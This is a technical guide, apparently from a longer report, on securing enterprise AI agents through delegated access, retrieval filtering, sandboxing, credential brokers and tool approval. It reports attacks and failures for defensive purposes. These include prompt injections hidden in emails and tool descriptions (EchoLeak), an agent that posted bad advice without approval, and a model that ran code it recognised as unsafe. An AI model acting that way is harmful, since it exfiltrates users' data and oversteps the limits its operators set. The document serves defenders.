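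Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had the simulated customer complete an unrelated, honest request before starting the attack. Across six models, this raised the average failure rate by a further 17%. Two added defences lowered the failure rate by only 8% to 9% on average. This is another reason for a company to put its rules in the tools, and it should also include long, friendly conversations in its tests.

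The retailer could test its refund agent in this order:

1. **Test the tools without the model.** A tester sends the refund tool another customer's order number, a second claim for the same item, an invented amount and a new payment destination. The tool must refuse every time. These checks follow fixed rules, so a single failure is a fault to repair and not a rate to tolerate.
2. **Test conversations in pairs.** For every forbidden request, the tester writes a similar honest one. The testers should include people who know the refund rules well, because Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, found that attacks built around the company's policy worked better than general-purpose tricks.
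3. **Check the records, not the replies.** The tester compares the order and payment records before and after each conversation. The correct result may be no change at all. *FraudBench* (2026), which simulates fraudulent callers to a bank, counts a refusal, a handover or keeping a fraud control in place as possible successes.
4. **Repeat each conversation.** In the airline study by Reddy and colleagues, the agent without checks succeeded in 29.6% of single runs, but in only 8% of tasks did it succeed five times out of five.
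5. **Keep some tests secret from the developers.** In an example from *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a coding agent built a retail service agent that passed all ten of the builder's own tests, then failed about two-fifths of the hidden ones. The failures involved parts of the policy that the builder's tests had never reached.
6. **Test the output and the handover.** The tester plants links and images in order notes and checks that the website removes them. Someone should also trigger every handover condition outside office hours, when a request may otherwise wait in a queue that nobody reads.

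The company should set the pass marks before it sees the results. The tools should pass only if they have no failures. The pass mark for conversations should depend on how much harm a failure could do, since a wrong answer about opening hours matters less than one about a legal deadline. Even if 300 independent conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable if the tools cap the loss at £100, but not if the model's judgment is the only safeguard.

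The retailer should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model, a tool, the policy or the standing instructions. A supplier may replace the model without changing the product name, so the contract should require notice of such changes or let the retailer stay on a fixed version. The first test after launch can be limited to a few hundred customers, with a low daily cap.

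## Deciding whose permissions a shared internal agent may use

Employees who use a shared internal platform have less reason to attack it than strangers have to attack a customer-facing refund agent, and the company can identify those who do attack it. But the platform usually connects to far more systems, and employees with very different permissions use the same agent. Outsiders can also influence it through the emails and documents it reads. The company therefore has to decide whether a request runs with the agent's permissions or with those of the employee who made it.

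### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case of this problem that predates AI agents. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

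Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file.

A shared assistant with its own account has the same flaw. Suppose an employee who cannot open the payroll folder asks the assistant what a colleague earns. The document store checks only the assistant's permissions, which cover the folder, so it returns the file. This requires no break-in, and the employee may not know that the information is restricted. Instructing the model to refuse such requests is a weak remedy, because the model has no reliable record of who may read what.

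Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that whoever tells a program which file to use should at the same time give it the authority to use that file. Delegated access applies a similar idea to agents, because the agent's authority to open a document comes from the employee who asked.

The flaw returns if the agent keeps its own account with broad access as a fallback. A developer might add one so that searches don't fail when an employee lacks permission, but the agent would then fetch the documents that the employee isn't allowed to see.

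### Three choices of identity

| | One shared account | The employee's own login | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent signs in | With the same account for everyone | With the employee's password, key or session | With a token that names both the employee and the agent |
| What goes wrong | Employees obtain documents they could not open themselves | The agent can do everything the employee can | Set-up is harder, and planted text can still misuse the employee's access |
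| What the resource's log shows | The agent, but not who asked | The employee, but not the agent | Both |
| When it is acceptable | Every user may see everything the account can read | A supervised task in an old system that supports nothing better | The normal choice for restricted data |

**A shared account** suits an assistant that answers questions from the staff handbook, because every employee is allowed to read it. It is no longer suitable once someone connects a second source that contains restricted documents. The harness may keep its own record of who asked what, but an investigator has to match that record to the document store's log by time, which is difficult when dozens of employees use the assistant at once.

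Some tasks, such as a nightly check of stock levels, run without a request from an employee, so the agent needs its own account for them. Each task should have a separate account with only the permissions it needs, so that an employee cannot use the stock-checking account by chatting with the assistant.

A shared agent can use **the employee's own login**, as agents did at the private equity firms and insurers mentioned earlier. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls sharing credentials this way the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. The agent's actions are recorded as the employee's, and monitoring is weaker because rate limits and alarms for unusual behaviour are designed for credentials used by one person with fairly steady habits.

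Companies often choose this option because it is quick. Identity teams told the foundation that they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems. Agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard are a harder case. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an earlier white paper from the same foundation, notes that these agents bypass controls built for programs. A company that must use one should give it a separate browser profile signed in only to the system it needs, and have the employee watch it.

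**Delegated access** requires the most work. Goel lists two drawbacks, which are the cost of running the infrastructure that issues tokens and workflows that stall when permissions are too narrow. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting for an assistant like the retailer's, which reads restricted documents.

### How token exchange works

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular task. The exchange can result in impersonation, where any system that receives the token cannot tell the program from the user, or delegation, where the program keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative.

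Suppose a buyer at the retailer asks the assistant about the delivery terms in a furniture supplier's contract.

1. The buyer signs in through the company's identity system, and the harness receives a user token. The token may include a field called "may_act", which names the assistant as a program allowed to act for the buyer.
2. The harness obtains a second token that proves the assistant's own identity.
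3. The harness sends both tokens to the company's authorization server and asks for permission to read from the document store.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and the company's policy. It then issues a new token that works only at the document store and expires after five minutes.
5. The harness presents the new token with its request for the contract.
6. The document store checks the token, then checks whether the buyer may open this document and whether the assistant may. It records both names with its decision.

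The model requests a search, and the harness handles the token exchange. The tokens never enter the text that the model reads, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal them.

The new token contains these fields:

| Field | Content in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The retailer's authorization server | Identifies the issuer |
| sub | The buyer | Identifies the person the agent is acting for |
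| act | The shared assistant | Identifies the program that is acting |
| aud | The document store | Limits where the token works |
| scope | Read documents | Limits what the token permits |
| nbf and exp | 10:00 and 10:05 | Set the start and end of its validity |

The assistant can read a document only if the buyer's permissions, its own permissions and the token's scope all allow it. Suppose the buyer can open 6,000 documents, including 300 legal files that the company bars the assistant from reading. That leaves 5,700. If the token covers only the purchasing library, which holds 900 of those, the assistant can read 900 documents for this request. An instruction planted in a supplier's email could make the assistant read those 900, but not the other 399,100 in the store.

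### Where delegation breaks down

**The harness sends only the user token.** Jones and colleagues point out that delegation is impossible without a token for the acting program. The server may still issue a valid token, but the agent then impersonates the user. Everything appears to work, so the company may notice the mistake only when it investigates an incident and finds no trace of the agent in the logs.

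A single token for several services can give an agent more access than it needs. Under the standard, a program that requests several permissions at several services is requesting every permission at every service. An agent that needs to read payroll data and write to a report folder might request "read" and "write" for both, and so be able to change payroll records. The harness should request a separate token for each service.

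**Tokens last too long.** The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, but its members found a production system whose tokens lasted four months. Short expiry matters because exchanging a user's token for an agent's token does not normally link the two, so cancelling the user's token may leave the agent's token working until it expires.

Some tasks last longer than an access token. An agent that sets up accounts for a new employee, for example, may work for days. South suggests giving such an agent its own lasting delegated identity, and sending a request to the responsible person's phone when the agent needs permission for something unusual. The agent can obtain a new short-lived token for each step. A lasting identity is also a valuable target for attackers, so the company must be able to remove it from every connected system.

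**The last connection can use a different account.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers authorization between an agent and an MCP server. South noted in October 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised how that server signs in to the system behind it, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. If the server uses one powerful account for everyone, it becomes the confused deputy, even when the agent has presented a valid delegated token.

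**One agent calls another.** A token can list earlier agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues specify that the resource must consider only the user and the agent now acting when it decides on access. The company therefore has to reduce the permissions each time one agent hands work to another, because the resource can't use the token's history to correct permissions that are too broad.

Products may also record the acting agent differently. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a standard proposed in April, that existing specifications provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent the agent across different kinds of token. Another proposal, *AI-Auth* (2026), would preserve the user's identity through to the access decision and the audit trail. Until vendors agree, a company should inspect the tokens and logs a product generates before accepting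 a claim that it supports delegation.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Most internal assistants find information through a search index, which the company builds by dividing its documents into short passages. When an employee asks a question, the harness retrieves the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's input. The index often contains documents from every department, and the search ranks passages by relevance alone, so a question about salaries will tend to retrieve payroll files no matter which employee asks it.

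As with customer records, the harness has to remove forbidden passages before the model receives them.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested such a filter in OGX, an open-source platform for running agents. They created 300 documents for three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared the system but were not allowed to see each other's data. They then sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it, none did.

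Another test used 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as a claim to be an administrator. Between 62% and 80% retrieved another department's data without the filter, and none did with it. The wording of a query cannot change the filter's result, because the filter compares the user's identity with labels on the documents.

These tests used invented documents with correct labels. The queries were designed to find forbidden material, so the high leakage rates don't show how often an ordinary question would expose something. The zero leakage rate doesn't carry over to a company whose labels are wrong. If someone has accidentally shared a payroll file with all staff, the filter will let the assistant quote it to any employee. Before launch, the company should look for sensitive files with very wide access, since an assistant makes them much easier to find.

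**Filtering after the search can leave out passages the user is allowed to see.** Some search systems find the best matches in the whole index and only then remove the forbidden ones. Arceo and Narsing tested a system that retrieved five times as many passages as it needed, to allow for removals. It found all the passages it should have in an index of 100, but only 10% in an index of 1,000 and 0.2% in an index of 50,000, because passages from other departments had taken up nearly all the places in the initial results.

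The retailer would have the same problem. A typical employee can read 1.5% of its 400,000 documents. If the search retrieved 25 passages without regard to permissions, and permitted passages were no more likely to match than others, an average of 0.4 would remain after filtering. About two searches in three would return nothing. The actual share would be lower because employees mostly ask about their own work. Applying the permissions from the start of the search avoids the problem. In the tests by Arceo and Narsing, the permission checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

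**The filter has to run on the company's server.** In the same tests, a filter in the user's own application also reduced leakage to zero, but a modified application could have skipped it and called the unfiltered search directly. Running the agent's whole loop on the server prevented this and added about three seconds per answer.

**The index has to follow changes in permissions.** When an employee moves from payroll to marketing, the document store may block their access immediately while the index still has yesterday's permission labels. The harness can check each selected passage against the document store again just before giving it to the model. If a question uses five or ten passages, it needs only that many checks.

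Departments can share a model as long as the harness filters what it sends to the model. A separate search index and model for each department would cost much more. But a retrieval filter can't protect information that is already in the model, so a company should not train a shared model on documents that only some of its users may read.

### Answers with several readers

Delegated access and filtered search are designed for cases where only the person who asks will read the answer, but many companies put their assistant in group chats, where other people read it too. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent is allowed to read salary data because the officer is, so it can disclose salaries to everyone in the channel. Okta describes a sales agent that reveals confidential negotiation notes from colleagues' deals in a team channel.

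OAuth doesn't determine whose permissions a shared agent should use, because it is designed for one person granting access to one program. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent serving a channel of twelve people, and finds no mechanism in current frameworks for combining their permissions.

The safest rule is to use only documents that every member of the channel may read. The harness can apply it as follows:

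1. Get the current list of members from the chat system, including guests from other companies.
2. Search with the permissions that all of them share.
3. Post an answer based only on those documents.
4. If the asker may read more, offer to continue in a private conversation. Make this offer under every answer, because an offer that appears only sometimes would reveal that restricted documents exist.

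This rule can make the assistant much less useful, because one guest with access to 20 documents limits the whole channel to at most those 20. The company may prefer to keep the assistant out of channels with guests. The rule also covers only the people present when the assistant answers. Someone who joins later can usually read the old answers, so a channel with an assistant needs either a fixed membership or a history that new members cannot see.

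### Memory shared between users

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. Suppose a personnel manager asks the retailer's assistant to help plan a warehouse closure, and the assistant saves a note that the warehouse will close in June. A week later, a warehouse worker asks about summer shifts. If the assistant uses the same memory for both employees, it may mention the closure. The document filter does not prevent this, because the information comes from the saved note, not the restricted document.

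The OpenID Foundation warns that vendors' memory features can carry sensitive data from one context into another without the user realising it. Arceo and Narsing identify a similar weakness in long conversations, where the harness keeps earlier material without rechecking whether the user may still see it.

Each employee should therefore have a separate memory by default. If a team needs a shared one, every note should carry the access restrictions of the documents and conversation it came from, and the harness should check those restrictions each time it uses the note. The same applies to stored search results and to answers the platform saves for reuse.

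An instruction planted in one employee's email can also spread through shared memory into conversations with people who never received the email. The harness should save text from outside the company to a shared memory only after a person has reviewed it.

### Fitting permissions to each task

Even with perfect delegation, an assistant can use everything that the employee may use. Most tasks need much less. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, published in July, proposes choosing permissions separately for each task. An agent would receive a permission only if it met all three of these conditions:

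- The employee's department may use it.
- A separate model, which reads the employee's request, predicts that the task needs it.
- It does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

An engineer's agent asked to summarise an internal wiki page would only be able to read the wiki. The predicting model can make mistakes, and an attacker might influence it through text the employee pastes into the request. Even then, the fixed rules on departments and combinations would still apply.

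To prepare a test of this design, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests for an imaginary software company with six departments. In a second run, the model selected the minimum permissions for each request from a list of 15, such as reading the customer database or sending external email. Noyan then chose permissions for 60 of the requests without seeing the model's choices, and afterwards reviewed the 20 disagreements. The model had been right in ten, Noyan in eight, and two were unclear.

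| Result for the 60 requests | Compared with Noyan's first choices | After review of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with every permission correct | 68.3% | 85.0% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.917 | 0.967 |
| Rate of granting unneeded permissions | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Rate of withholding needed permissions | 8.1% | 4.4% |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is more informative here than percentage agreement because most tasks need only two to four of the 15 permissions, and two reviewers who refused almost everything would agree most of the time.

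The figures suggest that a language model can judge fairly well what a written request requires. They do not show that the design stops attacks, because Noyan had not yet trained the predicting model or tested the whole system. One person both made the human choices and settled the disagreements. Even after the review, 15% of requests had at least one wrong permission. Usually a permission was missing, which may cause an agent to fail halfway through a task.

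Permissions are even harder to set for open-ended work. An agent investigating a software fault may seem to need only the fault report, but then have to read and run the code. If it can request more permissions as it works, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it request them. If it can't, the company has to grant them in advance or let the task fail.

The study is more immediately useful for showing gaps in the departments' limits. In the first version, 46 requests described plausible work but needed a permission that the department did not have. The finance department, for example, had no access to the task-tracking system. After Noyan corrected the limits and clarified the company's policy, only three such cases remained. A company can test its own limits against real requests before enforcing them. Noyan also suggests a trial period in which the platform lets agents use their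 department's full permissions but records every action that the stricter rules would have blocked.

Agents that each have suitable permissions can still be unsafe together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review should also cover what an agent can cause others to do. A help-desk agent might have no access to customer data but be able to approve other people's requests for it. Its own permissions look harmless, but a planted instruction could cause it to give someone else access to the data. Parisel proposes a mathematical method for finding such links from a company's permission records and illustrates it with an example, but does not test it on a real company.

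### EchoLeak and the Meta incident

Two incidents show what delegated access can't prevent.

**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send out confidential information through an image request, as in the attack on Copilot Cowork. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

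Delegated access would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot already worked within the employee's permissions and the attack stole only data the employee was entitled to read. Those permissions limited the damage, since a shared account with access to the whole company's files would have exposed far more. Per-task permissions could have limited it further, but not for a question that required both mail and internal documents. The failure was in Copilot's output, and blocking images from unapproved addresses would have closed this route. Keeping outsiders' emails out of any request that also retrieves confidential files would have helped too.

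Meta's in-house agent caused an incident in March 2026 with no attacker involved. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted inaccurate advice on the forum without approval, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). An engineer followed the advice and made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who should not have had access. Meta confirmed the incident, and Knowles (2026) reported in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta classed it as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

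Delegated access could have stopped the post if the agent's token had given it read-only access to the forum. A token with the colleague's full permissions would have allowed the post, because employees may write on the forum. Delegation would not have stopped the exposure, because a person changed the access settings with their own permissions and could have done the same after reading bad advice from the agent in a private chat. If the access system had required a second person to approve any large widening of access, that rule would have applied wherever the advice came from.

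### Acceptance tests

The retailer can test its assistant with two trial accounts, one with a buyer's permissions and one with a payroll clerk's. The tester puts a document containing an invented project name in the payroll folder. If the name appears anywhere else, there is a leak.

1. **Ask from both accounts.** The clerk should receive the project name, which shows that the search works. The buyer should not, even after asking for a summary, a translation or a list of file titles.
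2. **Read the document store's log.** Each entry should name the employee and the agent. The OpenID Foundation also recommends recording who issued the permission, what it covered, how long it was valid and whether the resource allowed the action.
3. **Send faulty tokens.** The tester tries an expired token, a token for another service and a token without the agent's identity. The document store must refuse all three.
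4. **Switch off the authorization server.** The assistant should report that it can't search. If it still finds restricted documents, it probably has a fallback account.
5. **Withdraw the clerk's access.** The tester measures how long the assistant continues to reveal the project name through the index, saved answers or memory.
6. **Use a group chat.** The clerk asks about the project in a channel that includes the buyer. The answer must not contain the name. The tester then adds a new member and checks which old answers that person can read.
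7. **Test the memory.** The clerk discusses the project with the assistant, and the buyer asks about current projects the next day.
8. **Send an email from outside.** The email contains a harmless instruction to include the project name in a link. The tester opens a conversation from the clerk's account, which may read the name, and checks whether the name leaves the company. Permissions can't stop this attack, so the test shows whether the limits on output work.
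9. **Run a hundred ordinary requests.** Staff from each department supply them, and the tester counts how many fail for lack of a permission. A high number will tempt someone to give the assistant a broader account.

As with the refund tool, the retailer should fix even a single leak in the first seven tests before launch. The eighth test's result depends partly on the model, so the tester should repeat it with many different emails. The retailer should rerun all eight tests whenever it connects a new data source, since each source has its own permissions and sign-in method.

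## Containing the code, tools and network access of a shared platform

Delegated access limits which records an agent can open for an employee, but not what the agent does with the data afterwards, so a series of permitted steps can still leak data. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents in research computing centres, gives the example of a researcher who belongs to two projects. A planted instruction could make the researcher's agent read data from one project and disclose it through a channel approved for the other. Account permissions would not flag this, because the researcher is a member of both.

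This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 147 tasks involving files, databases, a browser and other tools. It planted fake passwords and keys (canaries) in the material and searched the agents' later actions for them. In tasks where the agent could have left the credentials out, such as writing a summary or a script, it still carried them across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. Detailed instructions cut the rate to as little as 0.3%, but general reminders helped little and the effect varied between models.

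A company can contain such an agent in this order:

1. Isolate the code that the agent runs.
2. Block outbound connections, then allow the few that the work requires.
3. Remove passwords and keys from the agent's surroundings.
4. Approve each tool, alone and in combination with the others.
5. Recheck tools when they change.

Isolation and network limits come first because they also contain mistakes in the later steps.

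### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

The second of IBM Research's 2025 penetration tests shows what can happen when these protections are missing. Eykholt and colleagues tested a platform on which an AI service's customers could build chatbot agents and publish them at public addresses. Two of its tools, a Python interpreter and one that let customers write their own tools, ran code on the service's own servers. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a place to experiment and expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent.

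When the testers asked an agent for code that would give them remote control of its container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a test function that ran a customer's code without involving the model, so better safety training would not have prevented attacks through that function.

| What was missing | What this exposed |
|---|---|
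| Limits on outbound connections | Code in the container could contact any outside address |
| Strict filtering of requests to the operating system | The container could reach sensitive resources on its host machine |
| Clean-up of the container before use | Certificates, addresses of internal services and system details that could help an intruder go further |
| Deletion of storage between sessions | One user could find files left by another |

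The last fault would be especially damaging on a shared internal platform. If a payroll clerk's agent leaves a salary spreadsheet in the container, a warehouse worker's agent could find it there later, even if the document store checks permissions correctly.

### Isolating execution

All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel may let code escape into the host and from there into other users' containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so escaping from it requires a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud services Lambda and Fargate and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with a stripped-down kernel.

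Google's gVisor is a compromise between the two. It intercepts a container's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, and handles them in a separate program. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes its use in a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. There, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, which is negligible when a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files took 20% to 40% longer, which could matter for an agent that processes large datasets.

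An ordinary container may be enough if every user of the platform is allowed to see the same data. If employees with different permissions run model-written code on the same host, gVisor or a virtual machine is a safer choice.

Whichever option the company chooses, it also has to restrict what the agent can do inside it. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent under an account without administrator rights, blocking unnecessary system calls and file access, and removing programs and sensitive files that the task doesn't need. Each session should start in a fresh environment, and the platform should delete that environment's storage when the session ends. If the employee wants to keep a result, the harness can save it to the document store, where the usual permissions apply. The drawback is that the next session has to load its files and software again.

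### Limiting outbound connections

If a platform blocks outbound connections by default, each kind of agent needs its own list of approved destinations. In Maiti's design, research agents could contact the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents could contact the model provider and two messaging services.

These lists need constant upkeep. Large online services often change their IP addresses, so a rule based on those addresses may suddenly block legitimate work. Developers also need temporary exceptions for new destinations, and each exception should have an expiry date.

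A proxy, a server that relays the agent's connections, can apply the rules to names instead. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* (2026) looks up the address behind a name, checks it and connects to that same address, so an attacker can't redirect the connection by pointing the name at a different machine after the check.

An agent can leak data even through an approved destination. A rule that allows GitHub, for example, lets the agent reach a stranger's project there as well as the company's. *Tracekit Box* warns that some package download sites fetch material from elsewhere on request, so an agent could use them to relay data from its workspace. The company can reduce these risks by keeping its own copy of the packages and having the proxy check which account or project each request concerns.

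### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Before the hardening work, Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, including keys for GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. A planted instruction could have made either agent disclose its credentials.

A credential broker prevents this by holding the keys in a separate program:

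1. The agent's code sends a request that names the service but contains no key.
2. The broker checks that the request is going to the approved service.
3. The broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer.

*Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder instead of a key. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to that key's service, and blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read. To do this, it must decrypt traffic to the service, and it refuses some types of connection that it can't inspect properly.

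In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. All 16 of their checks gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded, but they could not find the key in the program's settings, in 12 common file locations or in requests to three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Another connector failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. This exposed nothing, but the connector did not work until someone corrected it.

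A broker makes a key harder to steal, but an agent can still misuse the access the key gives it. Kenney and colleagues scored the danger from a connector with excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without the broker and 15 with it. These scores are their own judgements, but the small difference makes sense because a broker that adds a powerful key to every request also adds it to harmful ones.

Some brokers give the agent a temporary credential instead of forwarding its requests. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, according to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), so the agent may still have access after the broker is switched off. If the broker keeps the key and forwards each request, switching it off immediately ends the agent's access through it.

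### Why a list of allowed commands is a weak limit

Many companies try to make a command line safe by listing the commands an agent may use. IBM's test of the GitHub assistant showed that some permitted commands can start other programs. A more basic problem is that an agent may use one program for almost everything. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, tested agents with a command line on three business platforms. On ServiceNow's platform, 97.3% of one agent's tool calls used the same program, which sends web requests.

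An agent allowed to run that one program can do everything its account permits on the platform. Forbidding the program achieves little, because the agent can write a short script that sends the same requests. Bechard and colleagues therefore regard the credential as the thing to control. If the agent has a role-scoped account, with only the permissions of one job, the platform rejects forbidden changes whether they come from a command, a script or a tool. An agent that only looks things up should have a read-only account.

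Replacing the command line with a catalogue of narrow tools can make a general-purpose agent much less useful. The table shows results for 330 tasks on ServiceNow's platform.

| What the agent could use | Claude Sonnet 4.6: tasks completed (average cost) | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks completed (average cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 83 narrow tools | 11.5% ($0.76) | 16.1% ($0.66) |
| Command line | 73.6% ($0.78) | 79.1% ($1.94) |
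| One general tool for requests to the platform | 72.6% ($0.17) | 79.5% ($0.22) |

The narrow tools came from a publicly available MCP server and could not perform 210 of the 330 tasks. On the other 120, Sonnet completed 24.2% with them, compared with 75.8% using the command line, partly because the tools left out fields that the tasks required. A better set of tools would narrow the gap, and the problem doesn't arise for a refund agent with six fixed actions.

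The narrow catalogue did not reliably limit the agent's access either. In 12 tasks, the agent created a script on the platform and ran it there, which gave it access to data that no tool offered.

For a shared platform, the general request tool looks like a good compromise. It performed about as well as the command line, and the company doesn't have to let the agent run code on its servers. The tool still needs a role-scoped account, because it can send any request the account permits. Tasks that process large files or update many records may still need a command line. For those, Bechard and colleagues suggest an isolated container, outbound network access limited to the platform, and a proxy that holds the credential. They did not test this arrangement, and in their experiments the agent could read its credentials.

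### Approving tools and checking every call

A tool registry lists the tools the company has approved. OpenAI recommends recording each tool's owner, the agents allowed to use it and its intended effect. The company should approve each action separately, because deleting support tickets is riskier than searching them, even though the same MCP server may offer both.

The registry becomes an enforced control only when a gateway uses it. For each call, the gateway can check that:

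1. the company has approved the tool for this agent;
2. the tool's description and inputs still match the approved version;
3. the recipient, amount or other details are within the limits;
4. the call does not complete a forbidden combination of tools.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts tools by whether they take in outside text, read private data or contact the network. A reviewer can use these categories to find dangerous combinations of tools. A single tool may fit more than one category, for example if it can both read a file and upload it. An agent whose tools cover all three categories has the lethal trifecta.

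The gateway can also use exact matching to track sensitive data from one tool to another. Li and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with one model. Fewer credentials crossed boundaries, and they found no clear drop in completed tasks. Exact matching can find a copied key, but not a confidential plan that the model has reworded.

### AgentBound's tests on MCP servers

A gateway can monitor the calls sent to a tool, but not what the tool's code does. An MCP server described as an address lookup tool could also read files on the machine it runs on. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each server in its own container to limit this access. A policy lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific folders and web addresses, and the container blocks the rest. On a shared platform, an administrator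 should give this approval, since employees may not know what a server needs.

Bühler and colleagues had language models draft policies for 296 popular servers from their source code. They asked 96 of the servers' developers to check the drafts. Seventeen accepted the policy, four rejected it, and the rest did not reply or were still discussing it, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on only 21 verdicts. Two of the researchers also wrote policies by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched these on 787 of 816 permissions (96%), and 28 policies matched completely. Most errors left out a permission, which may stop a function from working but doesn't give the server extra access.

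The researchers also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight, including attempts to contact unapproved addresses. It did not stop the attacks in five others, and it could block only some of the attacks combined in the last server. One failure involved a clock tool whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect payments made with a different tool. Neither tool exceeded its permissions, so only a check on the payment's recipient could have stopped this.

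The containers added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up and an average of less than a millisecond to each operation. They run on Docker, a common container system, so they share the host's kernel. AgentBound also installs the server's software before it applies the network limits, so malicious code that runs during installation could contact an outside address. A company can avoid this by installing the software in advance from a reviewed copy.

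### Enforcing policy in a separate process

Code that an agent runs may be able to alter a check in the agent's harness. Tran and colleagues propose putting a separate process beside each agent. It avoids this problem by taking its rules from a central system that the agent cannot reach. The process can allow a request, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask a person. By default the agent can send nothing, and each permission specifies a destination, a type of data and a purpose.

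The company must make this process the agent's only route to other services. This requires care in Kubernetes, the container management software in Maiti's design, because its standard network rules treat an agent and a process running beside it as one unit. If the rules let the process contact a service, the agent may be able to contact it directly too.

Tran and colleagues present a design but have not measured its speed or accuracy. The design checks what an agent sends but not what the agent receives, and it cannot control data once an outside service has it. Fixed rules also become harder to write when agents create other agents as they work.

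### Rechecking tools when they change

A supplier can change a tool at any time, so a company's approval of it can become out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 4.2% of them, the address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. A company that had approved such a server by name could be sending its data to a different machine without knowing it. The public registry doesn't record the definitions of individual tools, so a company has to save its own copy of a tool's definition when it approves the tool.

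Other measurements suggest that changes are concentrated in a small group of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of servers rewrote their descriptions in that time, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). These percentages differ from Kraishan's partly because Kraishan counted more kinds of change and only servers with several versions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* found that rechecking only the tools that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and regularly checking every tool.

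Fixing the version number is useful for software that runs on the company's own servers, but an outside service can change its behaviour without changing its version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers. After 22 days, seven tools gave different answers, although every server still reported the same version. Some differences are harmless, such as those from a tool that reports current conditions. A changed answer should therefore prompt a review, but the platform should automatically block a tool only if there is an unapproved change in what it can do.

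These reviews take time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the tools it tracked had changed or been removed by the time their server reached its latest version. A company that connects fewer tools will have fewer changes to review.

### Which controls depend on running the machine

| Control | Must the organisation run the agent's machine? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container, gVisor or virtual machine | Yes | Slower start-up and, with gVisor, slower file reading |
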